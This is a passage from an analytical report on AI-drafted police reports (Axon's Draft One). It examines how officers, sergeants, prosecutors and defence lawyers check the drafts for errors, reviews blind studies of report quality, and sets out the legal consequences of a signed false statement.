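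Draft One has also changed since the Manchester trial, which tested a version based on GPT-4. Adams limited his conclusion to "this first generation" of language models. Axon has since added dictation and questions for officers to answer, which should leave them less to fill in afterwards, and better language models may reduce corrections. But dictating and answering questions also take time, so only a new trial could establish whether officers now finish sooner.

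### What time data can show about review

Careful editing could explain why the Manchester trial found no time saving, but so could templates and data entry. The figures therefore do not prove that officers reviewed their drafts well.

Large time savings may come partly from officers skipping the best check on the draft, which is watching their body camera video. According to Denver7, Fort Collins officers had to review their video after every call and then write a detailed report. If the officer's 45 minutes included that review, the ten minutes he now spends would leave time to watch only a short recording.

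Leon County's average of 9.46 minutes is enough time to read a 400-word draft, correct it and replay a few passages, but not to play a half-hour recording in full. That may be adequate for a simple theft report, but an officer may need to replay much more of the recording for a disputed arrest.

Departments can use Draft One's audit log to detect the most hurried reviews. The time between an officer's request for a draft and his signature is the longest he could have spent reviewing it. An officer who signs an 800-word draft after one minute cannot have read it carefully, but one who signs after forty minutes may have replayed the recording or may have left the draft open while he answered another call.

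## Supervisors as a second check

A report that an officer signed after a hurried review still goes to a supervisor, usually a sergeant, who approves it or sends it back for changes. The sergeant often was not at the scene, so he cannot check the draft against his own memory of the incident.

### What a sergeant has to go on

A supervisor who wasn't at the scene can still find many faults in a report. Ian Adams, who led the Manchester trial, told RTI that busy officers commonly leave out a contact number for a victim or witness. In the same discussion, Christian Quinn, the former deputy police chief, described a list of questions he once wrote for officers taking car theft reports, because he thought at least one in ten of those reports was false. The questions included whether the owner could account for the keys and whether he was behind on his payments. A sergeant can see that an answer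 is missing without having met the owner. He may notice sooner than the officer, who knows the answer and can mentally supply it while reading.

False sentences that leave no gap in the report are much harder for a sergeant to catch. In the invented traffic stop, the report falsely states that the driver said the pouch was his. The sentence is clear and answers the question any supervisor would ask, so it makes the report look stronger. Fradella and White describe a false statement about earlier threats against a woman, and nothing in its wording would have exposed it either.

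Nobody seems to have measured how often sergeants watch the recording before they approve a report, but sergeants don't have time to do it routinely. A sergeant with ten reports to approve, each based on half an hour of video, would need five hours to watch all the video. Dowd (2026), a retired chief writing for the police news site Police1, describes a sergeant at two in the morning waiting for the paperwork so that the shift can end.

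The sergeant may not see what the officer changed, either. A police spokesman in Aurora, Colorado, told Westword that officers there typically paste the draft into a Word document, revise it and transfer it to the records system. He offered this as reassurance that nobody can submit a draft directly. But a sergeant who opens the report in the records system sees only the finished text, and can't tell whether the officer rewrote half of it or only filled in the placeholders.

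### A blind test with 92 supervisors

In 2026, Adams et al. tested how supervisors judge AI-assisted reports without knowing which reports were AI-assisted. They recruited 92 reviewers, all sergeants or above, who had been responsible for approving reports for an average of 21.8 years. The reviewers completed 354 evaluations of 80 reports from the Manchester trial, 20 of which officers had drafted with Draft One.

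The researchers call the experiment triple-blind, which usually means that the participants, experimenters and data analysts all lack information that could bias them.

The supervisors could not tell which reports involved AI. Adams et al. measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a reviewer finds a randomly chosen AI-assisted report more suspicious than a randomly chosen conventional one. The supervisors scored 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is random guessing.

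They also found no difference in overall quality between the two kinds of report, but they rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). If AI made no difference to the ratings, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. Adams told the ACLU that the estimated effect would move a report from roughly the 50th to the 36th percentile for perceived accuracy.

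The supervisors approved only about 22% of reports, which matches earlier estimates of how often real reports pass at the first attempt. They approved AI-assisted reports at the same rate as the others, even though they considered the AI-assisted ones less accurate.

### How much weight the accuracy rating can bear

Adams et al. compared the reports on six dimensions, and making several comparisons raises the chance of getting a significant result by luck. With six independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is about 26%. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here lowers it to about 0.008, and the accuracy result does not meet that threshold.

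The AI-assisted reports did worse on all six dimensions, which is some evidence that the difference is real. If each result were a coin toss, all six would land on the same side only about 3% of the time, which matches the researchers' reported p-value of 0.031. But this calculation assumes that the six results are independent, and a reviewer who dislikes a report may mark it down for clarity, usefulness and accuracy together. The p-value therefore makes the pattern look stronger than it is.

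The reviewers may also have rated the reports without seeing any footage. Neither Adams et al. nor the ACLU mentions that they were given any, and Adams et al. refer to "perceived accuracy". Without a recording, a supervisor can notice that a report contradicts itself or puts events in an implausible order, but not that it has the wrong man admitting to owning a pouch. The true gap in accuracy could therefore be larger or smaller than the one the reviewers perceived.

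The reviewers could not tell which reports were AI-assisted, so prejudice against AI is unlikely to explain the lower ratings, and the result is more credible than one from an open comparison. Still, it rests on 20 AI-assisted reports from one department, written with an early version of one product. It justifies a larger test with the recordings available, but it does not establish that Draft One makes reports less accurate.

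### Noticing a weakness and approving the report

The ACLU had worried that the extra detail and authoritative tone of AI-drafted reports would make them seem better than what officers write. The experiment reassured it that, even if others might be fooled, "experienced police managers are not". Adams et al. concluded more harshly that supervisors recognise that the reports are less complete, as one would expect from software that works only from a transcript, "yet approve them anyway".

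For a defendant, the approval matters more than the rating, because the prosecutor receives the same document whether the sergeant who approved it thought it weak or excellent. Adams et al. have the better reading on that point. Their phrase still needs qualification, because the supervisors rejected most reports of both kinds, AI-assisted and not. The equal approval rates are also imprecise. If the evaluations were spread evenly, only about 90 of them concerned AI-assisted reports, and the true rates could plausibly differ by ten percentage points in either direction.

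One possible explanation is that supervisors decide mostly on other grounds. An officer can fix a missing phone number in a minute, but a vague sense that the account is not quite right gives the sergeant nothing specific to ask for. He may send back both kinds of report for missing details and neither kind because of a vague doubt.

The supervisors' ratings also did not reflect how hard the reports were to read, whether measured by Flesch reading ease or by a Scrabble-style score based on letter frequency. A computer analysis found that the AI-assisted reports were more complex and written at a higher school grade level. An experienced sergeant may have no trouble with long words, but defendants and jurors may have to read the report too. Adams et al. recommend retraining supervisors to consider such readers when they judge quality.

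They consider the failure to detect AI less serious because "Detection is not what supervisors are asked to do." That is true, but knowing that AI drafted a report would help a sergeant decide what to ask. He might ask whether the officer forgot anything in a report the officer typed, but with an AI draft he would have more reason to ask who said the important words and how the officer knows. He can't recognise AI from the writing, so he depends on a disclosure in the report, and some departments have turned that disclosure off.

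The experiment also casts doubt on counting how many reports sergeants reject as a way for a police chief to find out whether AI has improved them. Adams himself suggested this measure to RTI for departments that care about quality. But the supervisors in his experiment rejected both kinds of report equally often while rating one kind less accurate, so a steady rejection rate would not show that accuracy had held up.

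Another way to assess the reports is to ask the sergeants. The Manchester supervisors whom Boehme and colleagues surveyed thought reports had become more complete, but the blind reviewers tended to find them less complete. The supervisors knew their department was trying out AI and may have seen the improvement they expected.

### Axon's own comparison

Axon has published a more favourable result. Its *Examining Quality and Bias* (2024) appeared on the day the company launched Draft One and describes the blind comparison in which 24 experts preferred the terminology and coherence of assisted reports. The experts had backgrounds in law enforcement, criminal law, and equity and inclusion. Axon gave them 60 narratives that officers had written alone and 60 that officers had drafted with the software and then edited. Kulkarni and colleagues report 113 pairs for what appears to be the same study,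 but they may be counting ratings.

| | Adams et al. | Axon |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 80, of which 20 used Draft One | 120, of which 60 used Draft One |
| Where they came from | A randomised trial in one department | A selection by length and type of incident |
| Readers | 92 police supervisors | 24 experts |
| Accuracy | Lower with AI (p = 0.038) | Not rated |
| Completeness | Lower with AI | Slightly higher with AI, not significant |
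| Language | Harder to read, by computer analysis | Better terminology (p = 0.033) and coherence (p = 0.019), by experts' ratings |
| Approval | About 22% for both | Not tested |

Axon kept its experts blind and assigned narratives to them at random. But it does not report assigning officers to Draft One at random, so the officers who used it may have been better writers or had simpler incidents to describe. Adams et al. made a fairer comparison in this respect because their reports came from a randomised trial.

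Axon also had a financial interest in the result, which doesn't make the scores wrong but matters when the company interprets them. Axon acknowledged that its sample was too small to confirm any advantage in completeness, neutrality or objectivity, then wrote that it could "statistically conclude" that the assisted reports were as good as the others in all three. But a sample too small to detect a difference cannot show that the two kinds of report were equally good.

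Axon tested five dimensions, so the correction for multiple comparisons applies here too and lowers the significance threshold to 0.01. Neither of Axon's two significant results meets that threshold. Anyone who discounts the accuracy finding of Adams et al. on these grounds has to discount Axon's findings too.

The two studies disagree less about language than the table suggests, because they measured different things. Axon asked its experts whether the wording suited the intended readers, including members of the public, and they rated the AI-assisted reports higher. Adams et al. measured word length and sentence structure and found AI-assisted reports harder to read. Experts may mistake polished wording for clear wording, and the supervisors' ratings likewise did not reflect complexity.

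Axon also reports that the assisted narratives used fewer "very active" words about suspects, such as "run", and suggests that this may better protect the presumption of innocence. Milder language can be fairer, but "walked" is inaccurate if the suspect ran, and a reader needs the recording to know whether he did.

The company may already have the most useful figures. For its studies of racial bias, it checked narratives based on 382 sample reports for consistency with the transcript and for missing facts. It compared the results by race but did not announce how often the narratives contained a mistake or left something out.

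### What a second reader adds

The calculation for one reviewer extends easily to two:

errors left = reports × share with a material error × (1 − officer's catch rate) × (1 − sergeant's catch rate)

At the hypothetical agency, 1,000 of the 10,000 reports contain a material error. If officers catch 65% of these errors, 350 reach the sergeants. If the sergeants catch half of those, 175 remain, and the two checks together have removed more than 80% of the errors.

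A sergeant's catch rate measures the value of a second review only if it is based on the errors the officer missed, which are not a random sample of all errors. Most are plausible sentences, and the sergeant reads the same fluent text with less knowledge of the incident.

Some evidence from office work suggests that fluent text can hide the same flaw from many readers. Atlassian, which sells workplace software, asked 903 office workers to evaluate a draft proposal with two fundamental flaws, and found that polishing the text with AI made problems harder to spot. The experiment used a business proposal rather than a police report, but it gives a reason to doubt that a second reading of the same text is an independent check.

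The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 errors, half obvious and half plausible. Officers catch 95% of the obvious errors and 30% of the plausible ones. The table assumes that a sergeant who has only the text catches 90% of the obvious errors that reach him and 10% of the plausible ones, while a sergeant who plays the recording for the most important statements catches 60% of the plausible ones. All these rates are invented for illustration.

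| Stage | Obvious errors left | Plausible errors left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| After the officer's review | 25 | 350 | 375 |
| After a sergeant reads the text | 3 | 315 | 318 |
| After a sergeant also plays key passages | 3 | 140 | 143 |

A sergeant who reads only the text of a report would catch half of all errors in first drafts, but only about 15% of the errors that remain after an officer's review, because few of those are obvious. A department that tested the officer and the sergeant separately on first drafts and combined their catch rates would expect about 188 errors to remain after both reviews, but the actual number would be 318.

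A second check can also weaken the first. Suppose officers know that a sergeant will read every report, so they review their drafts less carefully and catch 15% of the plausible errors instead of 30%. If the sergeant reads only the text, about 385 errors remain after approval, ten more than if officers had caught 30% and no sergeant had read the reports.

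## How prosecutors and defence lawyers have responded

After a sergeant approves a report, a prosecutor uses it to decide whether to charge somebody. If the case goes ahead, a defence lawyer checks the report for mistakes. Prosecutors disagree about whether to accept AI-drafted reports, and one of the first offices to take a public position refused them outright.

### King County's refusal

In September 2024, the King County Prosecuting Attorney's Office, which handles criminal cases in and around Seattle, told local police leaders that it would not accept any narrative produced with the help of AI. Daniel Clark, a chief deputy in the office, sent them a memo on 25 September because several agencies had asked about Draft One and ChatGPT. He wrote that "All reports must be produced entirely by the authoring officer." GeekWire obtained the memo through a public records request and published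 it in full.

Clark objected to most AI products on privacy grounds. Police must follow the security rules of the FBI's Criminal Justice Information Services division, and he wrote that public chatbots learn from what users type and can pass it on. Draft One met those rules, so his objections to it were about accuracy. He complained that Axon kept no copy of the draft and did not track how often the software made mistakes or how many of those mistakes officers fixed. Also, only the software determined which parts of the audio were unintelligible.

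Clark expected officers to approve false statements by accident, even when signing under penalty of perjury, because some errors "are so small that they will be missed in review". His example was an "otherwise excellent report" that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. He thought an officer with a lot to review before a deadline could easily miss this. The extra name would not stand out in a report that already listed several other officers.

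Clark then described a possible court case in which an officer testifies that his report is accurate and the defence proves him wrong. The officer blames the AI, but there is no draft to show that the AI made the mistake. This could also affect his other cases, because under *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 Supreme Court decision, prosecutors must give the defence evidence that favours the accused, which can include evidence that a police witness is unreliable. Many offices keep a "Brady list" of such officers. Clark warned that an officer who certified a false report could face these consequences and be unable to show that he had missed an error rather than lied.

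Axon requires a signature partly so that officers cannot blame the AI. Clark thought the signature made things worse for an honest officer, because the officer would have sworn to a mistake he did not make and could not trace.

Axon replied that it had calibrated the model to minimise speculation, and that an officer must edit, review and approve every report, "ensuring accuracy and accountability of the information". This doesn't answer Clark, who had explained why he expected officers to miss errors in that review.

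The memo is weaker as evidence of how often errors happen. It gives one example and does not say how many AI-drafted reports the office had seen, or how often officers who write their own reports name the wrong colleague. Clark's argument depends more on the possible consequences of a single error. One of his complaints is partly out of date, since departments can now have Axon save the first draft. A saved draft would help an officer prove where a mistake came from, but would not help the officer notice it before signing.

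The ban probably still stood in late 2026, though the evidence is indirect. Casey McNerthney, a spokesman for the office, defended it in April 2025 in FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use*. Later that year he told KIRO 7, "We don't want King County to be the guinea pig". The office restated the policy in June 2025. OPB's *Clackamas County District Attorney's office looks to spend on new AI tools* mentioned the ban in April 2026, but as something the office had announced in 2024.

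The ban also has a limited reach. When Seattle's police watchdog examined the employee accused of drafting internal reports with AI, it found that the prosecutors' memo did not apply because the matter was not a criminal case. The reports were of a type associated with the use of force, according to FOX 13 Seattle. The prosecutors' office also has to rely on police to follow the rule, since even experienced supervisors could not identify AI-assisted reports by reading them. McNerthney's office told Axios that most departments were still wary of using AI for official documents (*Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy*, 2025).

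### The Fair and Just Prosecution brief

Fair and Just Prosecution, a network of reform-minded elected prosecutors, argued more broadly against the drafts in June 2025. In *AI-Generated Police Reports*, Green (2025) advised prosecutors either to decline AI drafts or to set safeguards for their use.

The brief is most persuasive on searches, where a case can depend on a detail that looks trivial. In one of Green's examples, an officer on a lawful traffic stop sees drugs on top of the glove compartment, but the report places them inside it, and a judge rules the search illegal. In another, a car's owner refuses a search and the passenger urges him to allow it. If the report attributes the passenger's words to the owner, a court could conclude that he consented. These errors help opposite sides, but an officer could miss either one because the sentence reads well and nearly matches what happened.

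Green also expects expensive litigation about the software. Defendants could claim a right under *Brady* to its accuracy record, algorithms and training data. Prosecutors may be unable to supply these because the vendor treats them as trade secrets, and many prosecutors' offices lack the money to litigate the issue.

Before police use the tools, Green wants outside studies of their accuracy, including for the groups most affected, and a way for departments and vendors to correct recurring errors. She wants courts to settle when the reports are admissible and how much defendants may learn about the software. She also asks for training data free of bias, but concedes that this is not possible with current technology. A prosecutor who insisted on that condition would in effect be adopting King County's ban. The other conditions can be met, and her advice to find out whether local police use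 these tools is easy to follow.

Green's argument about workload is less convincing. She cites the Manchester trial as evidence that AI drafting saves little time, but also warns that easier report writing could flood prosecutors with trivial cases. Officers might file more reports because the work feels easier, even if it takes just as long, but she offers no evidence that they do.

### Assurances, warnings and a template

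Some prosecutors have relied on agreements with police. In Green's brief, Mary Moriarty, the chief prosecutor of Hennepin County, Minnesota, said her office had raised concerns and received assurances that police would not use AI to write reports. Four months later, MPR News' *Here's how one Twin Cities police department is using AI* (2025) reported that three Minneapolis-area departments were using Draft One, apparently including Bloomington, which is in her county. Bloomington may have used it only for minor cases that never reach her office. Even so, prosecutors who accept such assurances need a way to check them.

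In Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, the prosecutor's advice in September 2026 was to "be cautious", according to Jones. That advice leaves the decision with each police department. Saying nothing has the same effect and may be the most common response. An office can file charges based on AI-drafted reports without announcing that it accepts them, and Green found no way to know how most offices had responded.

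The Maricopa County Attorney's Office in Arizona, which covers Phoenix, chose disclosure. It became involved after a judge ruled on the arrest of a man whom a state trooper accused of driving drunk at about 100 miles an hour. The trooper's statement ended with a notice that Truleo's AI had helped generate the statement. According to *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026), the notice added that all the facts were "based solely on the officer's account".

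Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner, said he could not tell whether AI had written all or part of the allegations. He found that he could not determine probable cause and released the DUI suspect, although the prosecution could still go ahead, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026).

On 10 November 2026, Tom Van Dorn, the County Attorney's liaison with the police, emailed agencies a template for future notices. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reports that ABC15, a Phoenix television station, obtained the email, and *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (Focal News, 2026) describes its contents. Van Dorn admitted that prosecutors did not yet know what judges wanted. In his template, the officer states that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for tasks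 such as grammar and organisation, that every fact came from the officer's own investigation, and that the officer takes full responsibility.

The template has two problems. First, an officer who used Draft One could not truthfully sign it, because Draft One does much more than tidy grammar: it selects facts from a transcript and composes the narrative. Second, the template resembles the notice that had just failed. The trooper had already declared that the facts were his own, and Fenzel still could not tell what the AI had contributed. The template would not help him, because its wording is the same in every report.

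In a second case, police in Gilbert, a Phoenix suburb, arrested a woman on 12 November after a domestic disturbance. In a notice, the officer reported using Draft One, reviewing and editing the report, and believing that it matched his or her recollection. Fenzel found probable cause for two misdemeanours, but gave the evidence limited weight because he had little information about how much the AI had contributed. He rejected the felony charge for a different reason. It required the alleged victim to have reasonably feared imminent injury, but according to the narrative, the woman had made no specific threats and had not moved toward the victim.

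Raul Garcia, who represents the state police, gave ABC News a better answer than the one in the trooper's notice. He said their policy requires troopers to check each draft against body camera footage and correct any errors. The notice did not mention whether the trooper had done this.

These rulings could also discourage disclosure. Fenzel questioned both reports because the officers admitted using AI. If they had pasted in the same text without a notice, he would have had no reason to ask who wrote it. Unless the law requires a notice, as it does in Utah and California, a department that wants to avoid trouble in court may find it easier to leave the notice out than to explain what the officer checked.

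### What defence lawyers ask for

A defence lawyer first has to find out whether AI helped write the report. She can look for a notice of AI use, but if there isn't one she has to ask the prosecutor or request the audit log for the officer's recordings. *Generative Suspicion*, a practice guide by Resch in the magazine Criminal Legal News, tells lawyers to treat any AI-assisted narrative as unreliable until they can trace each fact to its source.

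The table applies the most useful requests to the invented traffic stop, in which the report has the driver claiming the passenger's pouch.

| Request | What it could reveal about the pouch | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Whether the false admission was there before the officer began editing | Exists only if the department saved it |
| Audit log | Which recording he used, and the longest he could have spent on review | Does not list his corrections |
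| Safeguard settings | Whether the software made him edit the draft or remove planted errors | Says nothing about what he checked |
| Dictation and typed notes | Whether he supplied the admission himself | Axon does not store them |
| Transcript | Whether the software confused the two speakers | Can look like confirmation of the error |
| Recording | Who claimed the pouch | Somebody has to listen to it |

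Resch's own list is much longer and includes the model's version and training data, any tests of its error rate, the vendor's contracts, and officers' feedback on their drafts. The feedback could be very useful. Axon's survey asks officers to flag problems such as "False Statements" and "Incorrect Timelines", so the answers might show how often a department's officers found them. Training data would help the driver much less, because it could not establish which man claimed the pouch. A lawyer with limited time should ask for the first draft and the recording before fighting the vendor over trade secrets.

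If the department kept no draft or log, Resch suggests asking the judge to exclude the AI-written material or to tell jurors that they may hold the missing record against the prosecution. Either request may be harder to win than he implies. Under the US Constitution, a defendant who complains that police failed to keep potentially useful evidence generally has to show that they acted in bad faith, and many departments used software that never saved the draft.

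Lawyers should also check the guide's claims before repeating them. Resch writes that Fair and Just Prosecution documented multiple cases in which AI-drafted reports contained errors that favoured the prosecution, including one about where police found contraband in a car. But Green's contraband example is hypothetical, and its error would have hurt the prosecution. A defence lawyer who cited it as a real case would be relying on an unchecked claim, as she accuses the officer of doing.

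### Questions for the officer

At trial, the lawyer can ask the officer how he checked the draft. Resch, drawing on law professor Andrew Ferguson's work, suggests asking what the officer compared it with, how long the check took, what discrepancies he found and which passages he changed.

In the traffic stop, the officer might testify that the driver claimed the pouch. The defence lawyer can then ask whether he remembers hearing this or read it in the report. If he says he remembers it, she can play the recording, in which the passenger claims the pouch. If he says he relied on the report, she can ask who chose the words "The driver stated that it was his". An officer who had written that sentence himself could at least explain what he meant. Green warns prosecutors that the defence could present the AI as the real author to cast doubt on whether the officer has first-hand knowledge.

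A saved first draft lets the defence lawyer ask these questions more precisely. If the officer changed nothing in the paragraph about the pouch, the lawyer can show the jury that the software's version went into the report word for word. But if that paragraph is accurate, the officer was right to leave it alone, and the prosecutor can prove its accuracy by playing the footage. Questions about authorship therefore work best after the lawyer has found an error, and she usually needs the recording to find one.

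There is little evidence yet of how judges respond to such challenges. News accounts of the two Arizona rulings do not mention a defence motion, and ABC News could not find out who represented the released driver. Fenzel seems to have raised the problem himself after reading the officers' notices.

### The hours it takes to watch the footage

Many defendants rely on public defenders, who often have too many cases to watch all the footage. In 1973 the National Advisory Commission on Criminal Justice Standards and Goals recommended that a public defender handle no more than 400 misdemeanours a year, a limit that many defenders now consider far too high. In a working year of 2,000 hours, a lawyer with that caseload has five hours for each client.

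If a defence lawyer has 400 clients and five hours for each case, watching two officers' half-hour recordings once would take her an hour. With four officers it would take two hours, leaving three to interview the client, negotiate with the prosecutor, write motions and go to court. She may also need to replay sections several times where voices overlap. She could check one disputed report this way, but could not do so for all 400 clients without neglecting other work.

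She does have one advantage over the sergeant, because her client was there. The driver can read the report and tell her that he never claimed the pouch, and she can go straight to that minute of the recording. He also has a much stronger motive than the officer to find the mistake. But he can help only if he sees the report in time and remembers the stop. A client who was drunk, injured or frightened may not know what he said, and some clients will deny statements they made. Clients are also unlikely to point out an error that helps them, or to notice one about something they didn't see.

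Many cases end in a guilty plea before anyone checks the report against the footage. A driver who can go home today by pleading guilty to a minor charge may not want to wait weeks for his lawyer to get the footage, even if the report is wrong. The errors that go uncorrected are likely to include plausible ones that strengthen the prosecution's case.

Prosecutors have started buying software for the same problem. KSL's *Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence* describes one such office, whose district attorney says that humans remain in control. OPB reports that prosecutors in Clackamas County, Oregon, wanted AI tools to help with discovery, trial preparation and exhibits. Defence offices could gain even more from software that finds the relevant minute in ten hours of video. But such software may rely on the same faulty transcript, so the lawyer would still have to listen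 to that minute herself.

### Why a prosecutor may doubt the signature

Quick drafts benefit a police department immediately because officers can return to patrol sooner. If a draft contains an error, the problems usually appear months later, and the prosecutor has to deal with many of them. A chief can reasonably be satisfied with a signature that makes one officer responsible for the text, but the prosecutor may have to call that officer as a witness, so she also needs the text to be true.

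King County's charging rules make this difference larger. The King County Prosecuting Attorney's Office's *Filing and Disposition Standards* (2026) require more than probable cause to file a charge, so that prosecutors don't waste time on cases they could not prove at trial. Prosecutors need enough evidence to take the case to a jury for crimes against people, and enough to make a conviction probable for most other crimes. A signed report may satisfy a sergeant, but a King County prosecutor has to consider how it will look once a defence lawyer compares it with the video.

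One error can also hurt a prosecutor in more than one case. Green warns that an office that learns of an inaccuracy, even an unintentional one, may have to flag the officer who approved the report as an unreliable witness and tell defendants in his later cases about it. This could weaken his testimony for years.

But prosecutors' interests do not always favour accuracy. Clark's memo is about an officer whom the defence proves wrong in court, and most cases never get that far. If the driver in the traffic stop pleads guilty, the false admission makes the prosecutor's work easier, and she may never learn that it was false. Her duty is to seek a just result, but given her workload, she has little reason to replay the recording when the case looks strong.

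Defence lawyers have the opposite bias. They can gain by casting doubt on a report because AI helped write it, even if the report is accurate. They also gain by finding errors that hurt their clients, which makes them good at finding them, but they have no reason to report errors that help their clients. If the software had attributed the driver's admission to the passenger, the driver's lawyer could have noticed the mistake by listening to the recording and said nothing.

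## What the signature does in law before trial

Most defendants never see a lawyer question the officer in court about the report he signed. Prosecutors and judges make the main decisions before trial from documents, and most convictions come from guilty pleas. A false sentence in the report can therefore influence a whole case without anyone asking the officer how he knew it was true.

### Decisions made on paper

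The prosecutor usually relies on the report to decide whether to file a charge. If police arrested the suspect without a warrant and are still holding him, a judge must generally decide within 48 hours whether they had probable cause (enough evidence for a reasonable belief that he committed a crime). The Supreme Court held in *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975) that the judge can rely on written hearsay and need not hear witnesses. Daniel Fenzel, the Arizona commissioner who could not tell what AI had contributed to a trooper's statement, was making this kind of decision.

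The judge who sets bail considers whether the defendant might flee or endanger someone. Lawyers for both sides can argue, but may have little to argue from except the report. A grand jury, which decides whether to bring a serious charge, hears only the prosecution's side and can rely on hearsay. Some states instead hold a preliminary hearing, where the defence can question a witness, but a defendant who accepts an early plea offer gives up that hearing.

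Elijah Manuel's case, which the Supreme Court decided in 2017, did not involve AI, but it shows how false police reports can keep a person in jail before trial. Police in Joliet, Illinois, found pills in a vitamin bottle he was carrying. Two tests found no illegal drug, but a technician reported that one pill had tested positive for ecstasy. An officer relied on the false reports to swear a complaint, and a judge ordered Manuel detained based only on that complaint. He spent 48 days in jail, most of them after the state laboratory had found that the pills contained no controlled substance.

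### How many convictions come from pleas

In fiscal year 2025, 97.7% of the 66,662 federal cases in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime* ended in guilty pleas, and the other 2.3% went to trial. A quarter of murder cases went to trial, but only 0.9% of drug possession cases did. Drug possession is the most likely charge in the invented traffic stop, where, according to the report, the driver claimed the passenger's pouch of pills.

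Most local police cases go to state courts, where the figures are rougher. Nolo's *How Many Criminal Cases Actually Go to Trial?* conservatively estimates that over 90% of cases end in guilty pleas, and cites sources that put the state figure near 95%.

The Sentencing Commission counts only people whom a court has sentenced, so these percentages leave out cases that prosecutors or judges dropped, and they don't mean that 95% of the people police arrest plead guilty. *Criminal Misdemeanor Dispositions* (2026) describes research by Cynthia Alkon and colleagues on almost a million misdemeanour cases in New York State, which found that dismissals were also very common and that their frequency varied dramatically from place to place. A dismissal would spare the driver a conviction, but by then he could have spent several nights in jail because of the report.

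A guilty plea also makes the report harder to challenge later, because the defendant gives up the right to question the officer and, usually, most objections to how police obtained the evidence. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors have no constitutional duty to hand over evidence about a witness's credibility before a defendant pleads guilty. The driver could therefore accept a deal without learning that the officer had signed false reports before.

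### Ferguson's two views of a police report

These early decisions are central to law professor Andrew Ferguson's 2025 article in the Northwestern University Law Review, "Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports". The ACLU quotes him as saying that the facts an officer records can change "the tenor, severity, and trajectory" of a case. He uses "generative suspicion" to mean suspicion that comes partly from the software's wording rather than entirely from what the officer observed.

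Ferguson contrasts two views of what a police report is for. On the narrow, instrumental view, a report moves information from the street to the prosecutor, so an AI draft is acceptable if it is accurate enough and costs less to produce. On the broader view, a report also serves to hold police to account, because an officer who stops, searches or arrests somebody has to explain why. An accurate AI draft could still fail on this view if the model supplied the explanation.

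Small changes in wording can have large legal effects. Law professor Mary Fan reviewed a 2024 draft of Ferguson's article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, and highlights his point that timing matters. If an officer searched a car and only then got the owner's consent, a draft that puts the consent first makes an unlawful search look lawful. Fan also describes his concern that the model could hide a lack of probable cause by adding details typical of such reports. A judge who has only the report cannot tell that those details didn't come from the officer.

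Ferguson is most concerned about misdemeanours and low-level felonies, where police investigate little and a grand jury plays a minimal role. Misdemeanours make up more than three quarters of the criminal cases filed in the United States each year. Axon limits Draft One to minor incidents by default, which reduces the harm any one error can do, but lawyers also have the least time to find errors in minor cases.

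He also argues that tedious paperwork restrains police, since an officer who dreads writing a report may decide that a petty arrest isn't worth the trouble. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by comparing arrest numbers before and after a department adopted the software.

The main objection to Ferguson's argument is that the reports officers wrote themselves were never the careful personal accounts he wants to protect. Fan points out that lawyers have long read near-identical narratives in which officers changed only the names, dates and a few details. Some reports were probably also dishonest. After the Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that state courts must exclude illegally seized evidence, officers in New York began to report suspiciously often that suspects had dropped their drugs on the ground. A suspect who drops his drugs has not been searched, so the story avoided the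 new rule.

Ferguson accepts that many reports are mostly forms and stock phrases. Fan still finds Ferguson's case for authorship compelling, and an officer's own boilerplate does have one advantage over a model's, because the officer chose it and a lawyer can ask him why. The objection is stronger on accuracy, since an AI draft made from a recording might well contain fewer errors than a tired officer's template, and Ferguson cannot rule that out.

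Ferguson regards laws like Utah's and California's as a minimum, and wants courts, legal experts and defence lawyers to examine the technology critically. Courts will have few chances to do so when cases end in quick pleas.

### What an officer risks by signing

An officer who signs a false report can face criminal charges, but only if he knew it was false or did not believe it was true. Perjury also requires that the statement be made under oath or under penalty of perjury. Axon's default sign-off includes neither an oath nor a perjury declaration, though some police reports carry their own declaration.

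Many states have a separate offence for false police reports. California's, section 118.1 of its Penal Code, applies even if the officer never certified the report as true, and carries up to three years in prison. It too requires the officer to know that the statement was false, and it exempts the contents of statements the officer attributes to someone else. The false sentence about the pouch is attributed to the driver. A prosecutor could answer that the false part is who spoke, but the officer's honest mistake would still be a defence.

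Under section 125 of California's Penal Code, stating without qualification something you don't know to be true is equivalent to stating something you know to be false. This seems to cover an officer who signs a draft without reading it. But a person who actually believed the statement is not guilty of perjury, and an officer who has signed many good drafts probably does believe the next one.

A department can discipline an officer for carelessness without proving that he lied. The threat of discipline could make officers read drafts more carefully, but suspending an officer does not reopen the driver's case.

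The last risk for an officer is that prosecutors will have to disclose his past dishonesty to the defence, under *Brady* and a later decision, *Giglio v. United States* (1972). Disclosure can end his career even without a criminal conviction. Prosecutors have to judge whether an error he merely overlooked counts as dishonesty. Disclosing the error mainly helps defendants in his later cases who go to trial.

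### When a false statement voids a warrant

In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that a defendant can challenge the sworn statement, or affidavit, behind a search warrant, but it set strict conditions. Jerome Franks, a rape suspect, said that detectives had obtained a warrant to search his home by misreporting what two people at his workplace had told them. The Delaware courts had not let him challenge the affidavit.

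The defendant must first point to the false statement and offer evidence that the officer made it deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. "Allegations of negligence or innocent mistake are insufficient," the Court wrote. He must also show that the statement was necessary for probable cause. If he does both, he gets a hearing, where he must prove the officer's state of mind on the balance of probabilities. If he succeeds, the judge sets the false statement aside. If the rest doesn't establish probable cause, the judge voids the warrant, and the prosecution normally loses the evidence that police found with it.

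Suppose a detective uses the traffic stop report to get a warrant for the driver's phone, hoping to find messages about drug sales. The affidavit repeats the driver's supposed admission. His lawyer plays the recording, which proves the statement false, and asks the judge to remove the statement from the affidavit.

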